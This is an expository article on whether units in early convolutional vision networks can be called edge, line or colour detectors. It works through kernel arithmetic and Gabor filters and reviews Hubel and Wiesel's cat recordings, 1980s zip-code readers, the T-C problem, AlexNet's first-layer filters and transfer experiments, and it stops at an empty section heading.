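# Edge, line and colour detectors among the units of early convolutional vision networks

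## What a convolutional unit computes, and what it means to call it an edge detector

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that turns an image into an output, often a label such as "dog" or "truck", through layers of simple arithmetic. Training gradually adjusts most of the numbers in those layers until the network does well on a large collection of example images. In the early layers of trained networks, researchers keep finding units that respond strongly to edges, to lines of one orientation or to contrasts of colour. The first learned bar detectors appeared in small networks in the 1980s, and researchers have since found similar units in much larger ones.

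These units have become the standard example of a neural network whose parts a person can understand. If single units early in a network detect edges, it is natural to suppose that later units detect curves, then textures, then whole objects, and that one could explain the network by listing what each unit detects. Whether the findings support this broader conclusion depends on what "edge detector" means. People use the phrase for several claims that need quite different evidence, and the differences are easiest to see in a unit small enough to work out by hand.

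### From pixels to activations

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each position in each grid corresponds to a pixel, and the number there gives the brightness of that grid's colour, here from 0 (none) to 1 (full). White is 1 in all three grids, mid-grey is 0.5 in all three, and pure red is 1 in the red grid and 0 in the other two.

A kernel, or filter, is a small grid of weights, say three pixels by three. To apply it at one position, the network lays it over a patch of the image of the same size, multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. A kernel for colour images has one grid of weights per colour, so a 3×3 kernel has 27 weights, and all 27 products go into a single sum. The network then adds a constant, the bias, which training sets along with the weights. Finally it applies a nonlinear function.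 The usual choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. In symbols:

a = max(0, b + Σ w·x)

Here x stands for the numbers in the patch, w for the weights that multiply them, b for the bias, and a for the activation, which is the unit's output.

Convolution repeats this sum at every position of the image, with the same weights each time. Alekseev and Bobe (2019) write in *GaborNet* that reusing the kernel at each pixel saves memory and improves performance. It also means that a pattern in the top left corner produces the same activation as the identical pattern in the bottom right. The activations form a map of how well each patch matched the kernel. A kernel and its map make up a channel, and "unit" here means one channel, though many papers say "neuron".

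A layer has many channels, and the next layer takes their maps as input, just as the first layer took the red, green and blue channels of the image. If the first layer has 64 channels, each 3×3 kernel in the second layer has 64 grids of nine weights, 576 in all. There is often a pooling step between layers. Max pooling, the most common kind, keeps the largest number in each block of four and drops the other three, which shrinks the map and loses some information about the position of whatever caused the response.

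The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its activation at one position. For a 3×3 kernel in the first layer, that region is nine pixels, which can contain an edge but is too small to show a dog. A second-layer unit with a 3×3 kernel covers a 3×3 block of first-layer positions and therefore 5×5 pixels of the image, or 8×8 if there is a pooling step over 2×2 blocks in between. Early units can only respond to small local patterns, whatever the whole network has learned to do.

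### A horizontal edge worked through

Take a grey image, so that one grid of numbers is enough, a bias of zero, and a kernel with these weights:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

The kernel adds the pixel values in the top row of a patch, subtracts those in the bottom row and leaves out the middle. The following table shows the results for six patches. "Bright" means 1, and every other pixel is 0 unless the table gives another value.

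| Patch | Weighted sum | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Top row bright | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom row bright | −3 | 0 |
| Left column bright | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Uniform grey (0.5 everywhere) | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal edge: rows (1,1,0), (1,0,0), (0,0,0) | 2 | 2 |
| One bright pixel in the top row | 1 | 1 |

So the unit responds to horizontal edges of one polarity, bright above dark. The same edge upside down gives −3, which ReLU sets to 0. For vertical edges and flat areas, the weighted inputs already sum to 0 before ReLU.

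When the kernel slides over a 6×6 image whose upper three rows are bright and lower three are dark, its activations at the four vertical positions are 0, 3, 3 and 0 from top to bottom. The map is zero except around the boundary between bright and dark. If max pooling follows, every 2×2 block contains a 3, so the pooled map is 3 throughout. It still shows that an edge is nearby, but not which row it is in.

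Colour detection works in the same way. A kernel with weights of +1 throughout its red grid, −1 throughout its green grid and 0 throughout its blue grid gives 9 for a pure red patch. A pure green patch gives −9, which rectification changes to 0, and any grey or white patch gives 0 because equal amounts of red and green cancel. Such a unit is called a colour-contrast unit because one colour excites it and a roughly opposite colour inhibits it. A kernel can also detect an edge between colours. If the top row has red weights of +1 and green weights of −1, the bottom row has the opposite signs, and all other weights are 0, a uniform red patch gives 0 and a patch with red above green gives 6.

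### The Gabor function

Real kernels are usually larger than 3×3 and less tidy, and researchers need a compact way to describe the striped ones. The usual choice is the Gabor function, after the physicist Dennis Gabor. It describes a striped pattern that fades out from its centre. Mély and Serre, in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, give it with five parameters:

w(i, j) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

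u = i cos θ + j sin θ,  v = −i sin θ + j cos θ

Here i and j give a pixel's position relative to the centre of the kernel, with i increasing downwards and j to the right. The exponential is 1 at the centre and falls smoothly to nearly 0 far away. The cosine produces stripes, and multiplying it by the exponential makes them fade with distance from the centre.

The orientation θ turns the whole pattern. The wavelength λ is the distance from one positive stripe to the next. The width σ sets how far the hill extends, and so how many stripes appear before the pattern fades. When the aspect ratio γ is below 1, the hill stretches along the stripes, and when it is above 1, the hill shortens in that direction. The phase φ slides the stripes sideways under the hill, which determines whether the pattern matches a line or an edge. At φ = 0, a positive stripe sits in the middle with negative ones on either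 side, which matches a bright line. At φ = 90°, the centre falls on the boundary between a positive and a negative stripe, which matches an edge.

The worked kernel is a small Gabor filter. With θ = 0, λ = 4 pixels, φ = 90° and σ large enough that the fading is negligible over three pixels, the formula gives 1, 0 and −1 for the three rows. With φ = 0 and λ = 3 pixels instead, the rows become −½, 1 and −½. That kernel gives 3 for a bright line along its middle row and 0 for uniform grey.

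Alekseev and Bobe give a sense of realistic values with a network whose first-layer kernels are constrained to be Gabor functions with trainable parameters. Their starting set combines eight orientations, 22.5° apart, with five wavelengths from 4 to 16 pixels, and sets σ to about half the wavelength. If a kernel fits a Gabor function well, we know the shape of its weights and can predict what it will respond to in a simple test, but we learn much less about what the rest of the network does with the response.

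### Where the word "detector" came from

The vocabulary is older than the networks. In the late 1950s the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used fine tungsten electrodes to record the firing of single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light into the animals' eyes. Their paper, *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), was based on 45 cells, each of which they observed for between two and nine hours. One cell responded strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light, but not to a horizontal one or to a large spot that covered its whole receptive field. Their explanation amounts to the arithmetic of the kernel. Light in some parts of the field excited the cell and light in neighbouring parts inhibited it, so the effects of a stimulus that covered both parts cancelled out.

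Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) reported on a larger sample in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*. They classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple", which meant, among other things, that a map of a cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions was usually enough to predict, at least roughly, its response to other shapes. They were less sure of the maps for 117 of these cells, which they had studied mainly with moving stimuli. Seventeen of the simple cells had just one excitatory and one inhibitory region, side by side. The best stationary stimulus for these cells was two areas of different brightness, with the line between them exactly on the boundary between the two regions. Hubel and Wiesel called this stimulus an "edge". Which side was bright determined whether the cell fired when the light came on or when it went off. Shifting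 or turning the line slightly usually weakened the response greatly.

Such a cell closely resembles the unit in the worked example. Mély and Serre describe the standard model of the cell as a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function. The weights are a Gabor function, and rectification is one popular choice for the nonlinearity. Apart from the bias, this is the formula for a convolutional unit at one position.

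The 1959 paper describes its cells by the stimuli that drove them, but others called them detectors. Mollon's textbook chapter *Neural Analysis* (1977) lists Hubel and Wiesel's cells in a "catalogue of the feature detectors" that was by then very long. Mollon also recalls that in 1953 the physiologist Horace Barlow reported cells in the frog's retina that were particularly sensitive to a small moving object, and remarked that they could serve the frog well as "fly detectors". Researchers later found cells with the same properties in many other vertebrates, including primates. The label "fly detector" was a guess about how the frog used a response that all these animals shared.

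Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, described further pattern-specific cells in the frog's retina, reported in 1959, as performing "feature extraction", which engineers were then coming to see as a necessary first step in recognising patterns. In 1972 he developed this idea into a doctrine, which Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, summarise as the claim that individual sensory neurons encode individually meaningful features. They connect the doctrine with a picture of vision as a hierarchy, in which early cells extract oriented lines and later cells combine them into objects, and they count that picture among the inspirations for convolutional networks. People who studied these networks also inherited from this research the expectation that single units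 would encode meaningful features.

That expectation goes beyond what the recordings showed. The article *Perception and Reality*, which argues for a different account of vision, calls the step from selective cells to a visual system that works by extracting features "seemingly straightforward". The qualifier "seemingly" is fair, because a cell can prefer vertical slits without the animal's vision working by detecting them. The same is true of a unit in a network, though there it is at least possible to check whether the network works by detecting the feature the unit prefers.

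### Selectivity, detection and use

Selectivity is the weakest claim people make when they call a unit an edge detector. A unit is selective if it responds more strongly to one kind of stimulus than to the others in the test. The unit in the worked example is selective because it gives 3 for a bright top row and 0 for a bright bottom row, a bright left column and flat grey. But this result depends on which patches are tested. If we add the diagonal edge, which gives 2, the unit looks much less specific to horizontal edges. Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats have the same limit. They worked mostly with slits, spots and boundaries between light and dark, and the one that drove a cell most strongly may not be what would drive it most strongly among everything a cat might see.

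A detector of horizontal edges must respond whenever a horizontal edge is present, however the edge varies, and must not respond otherwise. The unit in the worked example fails both conditions. It misses every edge that is dark above and bright below, and it gives 1 for a single bright pixel in the top row, which is not a proper edge. A threshold cannot remove this false alarm without also missing faint edges. An edge that is 0.5 above and 0.3 below gives only 0.6, so a bias low enough to suppress the response to the pixel also suppresses the response to the edge. The activation depends on both how well the patch matches the kernel and how strong the contrast is, so an activation of 1 might come from the lone pixel or from a perfect edge at a third of full contrast.

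How much this matters depends on the images. If every pixel is either fully black or fully white and the bias is −2, the activation is positive only when the whole top row is white and the whole bottom row is black, so on these images the unit comes close to being a detector of bright-above-dark edges. In ordinary photographs, the same unit would miss every edge with less than about two thirds of full contrast. Anyone who claims that a unit detects edges therefore has to say which images the claim covers, and a test on clean synthetic bars may cover very few of the images of interest.

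If two units have kernels that differ only in sign, the sum of their activations responds to edges of both polarities. Mély and Serre describe a more refined circuit based on this principle, which squares and sums the responses of filters that differ only in phase. In such cases the combination is better described as a detector than either unit alone, which is one reason some researchers study directions, meaning weighted combinations of the units in a layer, instead of single units.

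A network uses a unit as a feature detector if later layers rely on the unit's response as a sign of the feature. The worked kernel alone cannot show this, because each unit in the next layer has its own weights for the edge unit's map. If all of those weights are zero, removing the edge unit would not change the network's answers, even if it detected edges perfectly. A unit can also affect the answers without being used as an edge detector. Suppose a later unit adds up the activations of the worked unit, its reversed twin and their vertical counterparts over a wide area. The total will be high for gravel and low for clear sky. Setting the worked unit's activation to zero, a procedure known as ablation, would then change the network's answers, perhaps noticeably, but the network would be relying on the unit as part of a measure of roughness, not as a sign of a horizontal edge.

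A network can therefore use a unit that is not a detector. The unit may miss half of all horizontal edges, for example, as long as other units compensate. Training does not particularly favour units that fit a human term such as "edge detector".

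## Designed and learned detectors in the small networks of the 1980s

Some engineers in the 1980s set the weights of line detectors by hand, because physiologists had found cells that responded to lines. Others let training set the weights and then inspected the kernels. A designed kernel reflects what its designer thought would be useful. Finding a line detector among learned kernels does not show that the task needed one, even though nobody specified it in advance. The networks of this period are small enough to check this by hand.

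### Templates written by hand

Histories of convolutional networks usually name the neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima introduced in 1980, as their ancestor. In lecture slides, Yann LeCun lists it among systems that stack layers of "simple cells", which perform convolution, and "complex cells", which perform pooling. The terms come from Hubel and Wiesel. Fukushima designed this layout, but the features, including the line detectors, came from training, and he called the model "self-organizing". The training was unsupervised, meaning that it adjusted the weights using only the images, without correct answers. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, name this as the notable difference from their own network.

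Denker, Gardner and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories designed their detectors by hand. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (1988) describes their system, which read digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The system scaled each digit to fit a rectangle of 20×32 pixels, straightened it if it slanted, and thinned its strokes to a skeleton, because the width of the pen has no bearing on which digit someone wrote. It then slid 49 templates of 7×7 pixels over the thinned image. Each template was a kernel that became active wherever its weighted sum passed a threshold.

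One template responded to roughly horizontal strokes, and another to the right-hand ends of such strokes. The second required the pixels at its centre to be on and a horseshoe of pixels around them to be off. A stroke meets both conditions if it enters through the open side of the horseshoe and stops in the middle, but not if it continues to the right. Denker and colleagues acknowledge that an isolated dot would also activate this template, but add that the images are not supposed to contain dots at this stage. The template is therefore close to a true detector of stroke ends, but only because earlier steps had cleaned the images.

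Denker and colleagues write that the human visual system is known to be sensitive to lines and the ends of lines, and that they "therefore designed detectors for such features". They cite Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 study of cats.

The system merged the 49 maps into 18. It joined some by a logical OR, for example to get a general detector of right-hand ends, and others by a logical AND, to get detectors of long arcs. It then reduced each map to a grid of 3×5 blocks, on the reasoning that recognising the shape of a feature takes precision but recording its position does not. A small trained network with 40 hidden units (units between the input and the output) used these 18 coarse maps to classify the digit. This network must have used the designed features as a group, because it received no other input, but it is less clear how much it relied on any one of them.

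To find out whether the preparation was worthwhile, Denker and colleagues also trained the classifier on raw bitmaps of the digits. They did the same with two older statistical methods, which label a new digit by comparing it with stored examples. All three methods had an error rate at least five times as high on raw bitmaps as on the features. Denker and colleagues took this as clear proof of the value of feature extraction. The result is good evidence for the preparation as a whole, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the line detectors, because the raw bitmaps had also not been thinned and had 256 pixels, while the templates worked on 640.

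### The T–C problem

By then a method for learning such kernels was already in print. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, presented the training procedure now known as backpropagation, and a revised version of the report became a well-known book chapter the following year. The procedure changes the weight on each connection by

Δw = η · δ · o

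Here o is the activation that the connection carries, δ is an error signal for the unit that receives it, and η is a constant that sets the speed of learning. For an output unit, δ is the difference between the correct output and the actual output, multiplied by the slope of the unit's nonlinear function. A hidden unit has no correct output to compare with, so its δ is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. This sum is then multiplied by the slope of the hidden unit's own nonlinear function. The rule contains no term for lines or edges, so a line detector appears only if changes that reduce the error happen to produce one.

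One of the test problems was to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares, in any of four orientations and anywhere in the image:

```
  T            C

■ ■ ■        ■ ■
· ■ ·        ■ ·
· ■ ·        ■ ■
```

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that no method can tell the two shapes apart using only the distances between pairs of squares. Each shape has five squares, which form ten pairs. In both shapes, four pairs lie side by side, two touch at a corner, two are two squares apart in a straight line, and two are a knight's move apart. A method must therefore consider at least three squares at a time.

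Rumelhart and colleagues gave each hidden unit a 3×3 patch of the image and forced all hidden units to have the same weights, so the network had to tell a T from a C with one kernel. To keep the weights equal, they added up the changes that the learning rule gave for every position and applied the total everywhere. All hidden units fed one output unit, which had to give 1 for a T and 0 for a C. Rumelhart and colleagues count each copy of the kernel as a separate hidden unit. In the terms used for channels, the copies make up a single unit, and "five active hidden units" means that this unit is active at five positions.

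Repeated training runs produced different kernels, each after 5,000 to 10,000 presentations of the eight patterns. The weights in the following table reproduce the reported responses. Only the ratios between them matter, since the trained values could be larger or smaller.

| Name | Weights | Response to a T | Response to a C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-centre off-surround detector | +2 in the centre, −1 elsewhere | +1 at one position | 0 at most |
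| Vertical bar detector | +1 in the middle column, −1 elsewhere | +2 at one position | +1 at most |
| Diagonal bar detector | +2 in the centre, +1 at both ends of one diagonal, −1 elsewhere | Active at 5 positions | Active at 3 positions |
| Compactness detector | −2 everywhere, with a positive bias | Off at 21 positions | Off at 20 positions |

"On-centre off-surround" is a physiologist's term for a receptive field with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory rim. When this kernel is centred on the free end of the T's stem, that square contributes +2, the next square of the stem contributes −1, and the crossbar is two rows away, outside the kernel, so the sum is +1. When it is centred on a tip of the C, that square contributes +2, but the corner beside it and the square diagonally next to it each contribute −1, so the sum is 0. No other position on either shape gives more than 0, so any threshold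 between 0 and 1 separates the T from the C.

Rumelhart and colleagues call this kernel an "excellent T detector", but it actually detects protruding ends. It works well for the eight patterns because only the T has an end that sticks out far enough. The kernel also gives +1 at each end of a plain line, and its +2 for a lone square is more than any T can produce. Denker's horseshoe template has much the same shape and also responds too strongly to dots.

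The vertical bar detector reaches +2 in two ways. If the T lies on its side, the crossbar fills the middle column for +3 and the stem subtracts 1. If the T is upright or upside down, the two squares of the stem give +2 when the crossbar falls just outside the patch. The long side of a C also fills the column for +3, but its two arms subtract 2, leaving +1. The name is fair in this case, though the response also depends on the bar being clear of neighbouring squares.

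With the diagonal bar detector the name is more misleading. These are its weighted sums around the upright T and the C, for a diagonal that runs from upper left to lower right:

```
       T                     C

 1  0 -1 -2 -1          1  0 -2 -1
-1  2 -1  0 -1          0  0  0 -1
-1 -2  0 -2  1         -1  0 -3  0
 0 -2  1  0  0         -2  0  2 -1
 0 -1 -1  1  0         -1 -2  0  1
```

Each number is the kernel's sum when centred at that position, and the outermost numbers come from patches that only just touch the shape. Five sums are positive for the T and three for the C, as reported, and the other orientations give the same counts. A diagonal row of three squares would give +4, but neither letter contains one, and the sum never exceeds +2 in this task. The label describes the weights, but the kernel solves the problem by being active at more places around the T, with its protruding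 stem, than around the C.

The compactness detector has no preferred shape at all. Its bias keeps it on at every position until part of a letter falls inside its patch, and a single square is enough to turn it off. Each small circle below is a position where that happens, as is each black square:

```
    T                C

○ ○ ○ ○ ○        ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ■ ■ ■ ○        ○ ■ ■ ○
○ ○ ■ ○ ○        ○ ■ ○ ○
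· ○ ■ ○ ·        ○ ■ ■ ○
· ○ ○ ○ ·        ○ ○ ○ ○
```

The T turns off 21 positions (5 + 5 + 5 + 3 + 3, row by row), and the C, which is more compact, turns off a block of 5 × 4 = 20. The output unit can distinguish the letters only by this difference of one. No single position distinguishes them. Rumelhart and colleagues call this "a truly distributed representation".

The same task, architecture and learning rule therefore produced at least four solutions, and which kernel emerged depended on the run. The vertical bar detector was only one of the kernels that worked, so telling a T from a C does not require detecting bars. Someone who knew about Hubel and Wiesel's cells and had seen only the run with the bar detector might well have concluded that it does.

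The all-inhibitory compactness detector was the most common outcome, which Rumelhart and colleagues attribute to the course of training and not to any advantage of the solution. At the start the weights are random, and the hidden units push the output in the wrong direction as often as the right one. The error is then smallest if the output unit gives 0.5 for every pattern, which it can do if the hidden units are inactive. In almost every difficult problem, training therefore begins by making the connections from the input inhibitory. Some turn positive later as the network begins to distinguish the patterns, but most stay negative. A kernel's final weights can thus retain effects of early training that someone looking for the weights' purpose would misread.

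An informal replication published online, *T-C discrimination*, gives some idea of how often each type appears, although its setup differs from the original. It used four kernels at once and always placed the letters in the centre of a 6×6 image. All ten runs learned the task. Of the 40 kernels, the replication's sorting rule classed 12 as bars, 12 as "mixed", 7 as off-centre, 5 as compactness detectors and 4 as on-centre. Its claim that every family appeared in every run is inconsistent with these counts, because five compactness detectors can appear in at most five of the ten runs.

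The sorting rule is also loose. It classes a kernel as a bar if any of eight lines of three weights holds more than 55% of the total, ignoring signs. "Compactness" means that a 2×2 block exceeds the same threshold, and a kernel with nine equal weights would already have 44% in such a block. This category differs from the all-negative kernel of 1985. Without a count for untrained kernels, it is hard to know how much of the 30% for bars is due to learning. The 30% that fit no category seem more informative, since these kernels belonged to networks that solved the task just as well.

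### A warning from the same report

Shortly before the T–C problem, Rumelhart and colleagues remark that most of their examples so far had hidden units with simple interpretations, but that hidden units much more often "are not readily interpreted", especially when a network has more of them than the task needs. In such networks, the pattern of activity across the hidden units matters more than the meaning of any one unit.

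One example is their network for adding two-bit binary numbers, which needs only two hidden units. In the minimal solution, each represents a carried digit, much as in addition on paper. When they trained a network with three hidden units, one came on if neither of the low-order digits was 1, and another if the sum was less than two. They describe the conditions for the third only as "more complex" and give a table of its responses to all sixteen inputs. The network still added correctly. The extra unit also helped with training, since networks with only two hidden units often got stuck on a solution that failed for 3 + 3.

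The T–C network had only one kernel, which makes it a favourable case for interpretation. Even so, its compactness detector makes sense only when its responses are counted over all positions. A network with dozens of kernels can divide a task among them in ways that can't be seen from any single kernel, which suggests that only a minority of its units will be interpretable.

### Kernels learned from zip codes

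In 1989 the Bell Laboratories group replaced its handmade templates with learned kernels and published the result as *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, *Neural Computation*). The new network passed a 16×16 image of a digit through two convolutional layers, a layer of 30 ordinary hidden units and ten outputs, one for each digit. The first layer had 12 kernels of 5×5 weights, which moved two pixels at a time and so produced 8×8 maps. LeCun and colleagues credit the T–C problem as the source of the shared weights.

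The network learned all its weights from 7,291 digits. It misread 102 of 2,007 new digits, or 5.0%. The older system, which used handmade templates, had misread about 6% of digits from the same post office. To reduce errors to 1% of the digits it accepted, the network had to reject 12.1% of the test digits, compared with 14% for the older system. LeCun and colleagues call this result "slightly better" and find it remarkable, given how much less specific knowledge they had built in. So reading digits this accurately did not require hand-designed line detectors.

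LeCun and colleagues devote one sentence to whether the network learned line detectors of its own. They write that some of the kernels can be interpreted as feature detectors remarkably similar to those known from biology and from earlier artificial character readers. Their first example is an estimator of spatial derivatives, which estimates how fast brightness changes in some direction. The 3×3 kernel for horizontal edges does this, so a derivative estimator is an edge-sensitive kernel. Their second example is a detector with an inhibitory centre and an excitatory surround, the reverse of the first kernel in the T–C problem.

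This is an early, cautious report of edge-like kernels in a convolutional network trained on real images. "Some" of 12 kernels could mean three or ten. The similarity was judged by looking at the weights, without fitting a function to them, measuring the kernels' responses to edges, or testing what happens when a kernel is removed. The report supports the claim that training can produce such kernels without anyone designing them. The sentence doesn't address whether the later layers used the kernels' output as a sign of an edge.

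Two details of the network also make "detector" a less exact word for its units. The copies of a kernel shared their weights but not their biases, so each of the 64 positions in a map had its own threshold, and the same patch of ink could produce a different activation in another part of the image. The nonlinear function was a scaled hyperbolic tangent, which is symmetrical about zero and gives negative outputs for negative sums, where ReLU would give 0. Reversing the signs of a kernel, its biases and all the weights that later layers apply to its map would therefore leave the network's outputs unchanged, so whether a kernel learned an inhibitory or an excitatory centre made no difference to what the network could do.

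The conference paper that contrasts its learning with the neocognitron's is easily confused with the journal paper, which the same group published in the same year. The conference paper describes a later network, with four first-layer kernels instead of 12 and separate layers for averaging. It has more units and connections than the journal paper's network but fewer free parameters. LeCun and colleagues made it by pruning an earlier design that had four times as many free parameters. They print one of the kernels next to the map it produces, but they do not compare the four with cells or with known feature detectors. The remark about biology is in the journal paper and refers to its 12 kernels.

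In both papers, the layout of the network limited what training could find. The journal paper justifies the small kernels by the proven advantage of extracting local features and combining them into more complex ones, the same hierarchical view of vision that had led Denker and colleagues to their templates. LeCun and colleagues also trained a network in which each of 40 hidden units received the whole image, and it misread 8.1% of the test digits. The local layout clearly helped, but it also restricted every first-layer kernel to a pattern of 25 weights, applied to images made up almost entirely of pen strokes. A useful kernel of that size is likely to respond to a piece of a stroke, its border or its end. The resemblance to cells in the visual cortex is real, but it results partly from the kernel size the designers chose.

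## First-layer filters of networks trained on photographs

When researchers began to train large networks on photographs, they found that the first layers consisted largely of striped kernels and coloured ones. Photographs, unlike scanned digits, contain colour, shading and texture, so the kernels could have learned to match many things besides edges. The best-known of these networks is AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each of its first-layer kernels has the same format as a small colour image, so anyone can inspect them by eye.

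### Printing a kernel as a picture

To print a first-layer kernel, one only has to convert its weights to brightness values between 0 and 1, since weights can be negative and brightness cannot. A simple rule is

brightness = ½ + w / 2m

where m is the size of the largest weight in the kernel, ignoring signs. A weight of zero becomes 0.5, a weight of m becomes 1 and a weight of −m becomes 0. The 3×3 kernel for horizontal edges comes out as a white row, a grey row and a black row. The colour-contrast kernel with +1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue comes out as a uniform deep pink, with red at 1, green at 0 and blue at 0.5. The pink contains some blue even though the unit ignores blue entirely, so the colours in such pictures need careful reading.

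Displaying kernels as colour images does not work beyond the first layer. Each kernel in AlexNet's second layer has 48 grids of weights, one for each first-layer unit that feeds it, and there is no sensible way to map 48 channels onto three colours. One can print each grid separately in grey, but a bright square then means only that a particular first-layer unit excites the second-layer unit from that position. The viewer still has to know what that first-layer unit responds to, and interpretation gets harder with every further layer.

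### AlexNet's 96 kernels

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters. The first layer has 96 kernels, each with 11×11×3 = 363 weights. Together they have 34,848 weights, less than 0.1% of the network's parameters.

"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) shows all 96 kernels from the first layer of its network. Many have parallel stripes that fade towards the border, like a Gabor function, in a range of orientations and several stripe widths. Others are smooth blobs of colour. The network learned both types from only photographs and their labels, without anyone specifying them.

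Krizhevsky and colleagues showed the complete layer, which is much stronger evidence for learned edge-like kernels than the brief remark about the zip code network. But they too judged the resemblance by eye, and they did not count the kernels of each type.

### Stripes on one processor, colour on the other

Krizhevsky and colleagues divided the network between two graphics processors to train it efficiently. Each processor held 48 of the first-layer kernels, and its second-layer units received input only from those kernels. After training, the kernels on one processor were mostly striped and nearly colourless, while those on the other were mostly coloured. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that this split appeared in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although which processor held the coloured kernels varied.

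In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) attribute the split to the missing connections, which turn the first two layers into separate branches, and not to the processors themselves. They found the same division when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first few layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on Places, another collection of photographs. They do not say how many networks they trained or how sharp the division was in each.

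Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop is responsible. If one branch happens to start with slightly more colour-sensitive kernels, its second-layer units can reduce the error by combining colours, which makes further colour-sensitive kernels more useful in that branch than in the other. They present this as an intuition and did not test the loop directly.

The division between coloured and black-and-white units also appears in InceptionV1, whose first two convolutional layers have no branches. Singular value decomposition, a method that finds the strongest patterns in a table of numbers, was applied to the weights between these layers, ignoring their signs. The strongest pattern separated coloured units from black-and-white ones, which means that the two types tend to feed different second-layer units. The next strongest seemed to follow the width of the stripes. If so, a network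 with four branches should divide by stripe width as well as by colour, and one trained to test this did. One branch had fine black-and-white stripes, one had mostly black-and-white stripes of medium width, one had medium-scale colour patterns and one had coarse colour patterns.

This successful prediction is better evidence than the original observation, but it comes from one small network, and the reader has to judge the branches by eye. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) describes the earlier observations as qualitative and offers a more systematic account based on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

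Voss and colleagues also report that in a deeper, though still early, layer of InceptionV1, all nine units that contrast black-and-white with colour belong to a branch with only 32 of the layer's 256 units. They put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 100 million. The branch has the layer's largest kernels, 5×5. As evidence that kernel size does not explain the clustering, they point to the next layer, whose 5×5 branch has all 30 of that layer's curve-related units and no similar concentration of colour units. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports specialised branches in later layers too. He studied directions in activation space instead of single units, and found them with a second network trained to describe each activation pattern as a combination of a few directions.

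The first-layer kernels can be sorted by eye into "stripes" and "colours", but pictures of them alone do not show whether this distinction makes any difference to the network. The connections to the second layer follow roughly the same division, so the distinction is more than a habit of human viewers. These connections do not show that any particular striped unit detects edges.

### What it means for filters to be general

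Two years after AlexNet, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues wrote in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) that networks trained on images all tend to learn first-layer features that resemble Gabor filters or blobs of colour. They added that any other result makes researchers suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. Their account shows how regular the finding was, but it also suggests a bias in the record, since researchers may fix or discard a network with an unusual first layer before anyone else sees it.

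Yosinski and colleagues call such filters "general", and designed an experiment to measure how general each layer is. They divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of network A into a new network, froze their weights, and trained the remaining layers on B, starting from random weights. If the new network did as well as the original network B, the copied features were general, at least with respect to B.

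Accuracy could also drop because layers that learn together may depend on each other in ways that training can't restore once one of them is frozen. To control for this, Yosinski and colleagues also copied layers from network B and retrained the rest on B. The original networks' first answer was correct for 62.5% of the test images. The following table compares the new networks with the originals.

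| Source of the frozen layers | 1 or 2 layers | 3 to 5 layers | 6 or 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the same half | As accurate as the original | Less accurate, especially with 4 or 5 | Nearly as accurate as the original |
| Network trained on the other half | Almost as accurate | Slightly less accurate with 3, clearly less with 4 or 5 | Clearly less accurate |
| Random weights, no training | Accuracy falls quickly | Near chance | Near chance |

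A first layer trained on 500 classes works almost perfectly for 500 others. The comparison with random weights shows that not just any first layer would do. Yosinski and colleagues also tried a harder split, between 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural ones. With all seven layers frozen, accuracy dropped by 25%, compared with 8% for the random split.

"General" here means that a network for another task can use the filters. Yosinski and colleagues did not test whether the filters detect edges whatever their contrast and surroundings. They moved whole layers between networks and recorded the accuracy of whole networks, without measuring how any unit responds to an edge. Good transfer does not show that a layer consists of edge detectors, since the second layer also transferred almost perfectly, although the description in terms of Gabor filters and colour blobs applies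 only to the first.

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) repeated the man-made/natural experiment with ConvNeXt, a more modern network that uses depthwise convolution. Each depthwise kernel is a single grid of weights applied to one channel, and a separate step with 1×1 kernels mixes the channels. Babaiee and colleagues froze only the depthwise kernels. Accuracy on the natural classes was 86.9% with or without transferred kernels, and still 86.2% when they shuffled the transferred kernels across layers before freezing them. The trainable parts of the network can evidently adapt to kernels in more or less arbitrary places, so successful transfer reveals little about what any one kernel does in its original place.

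Babaiee and colleagues also reversed the experiment in a small network of an older type, freezing the last layers and retraining the early ones. By the usual reasoning, the result would mean that the late layers are general and the first layers specialised. They use this to question whether late layers are specialised, but it is an equally strong reason to doubt that transfer measures what a layer has learned.

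### Surveys of many networks

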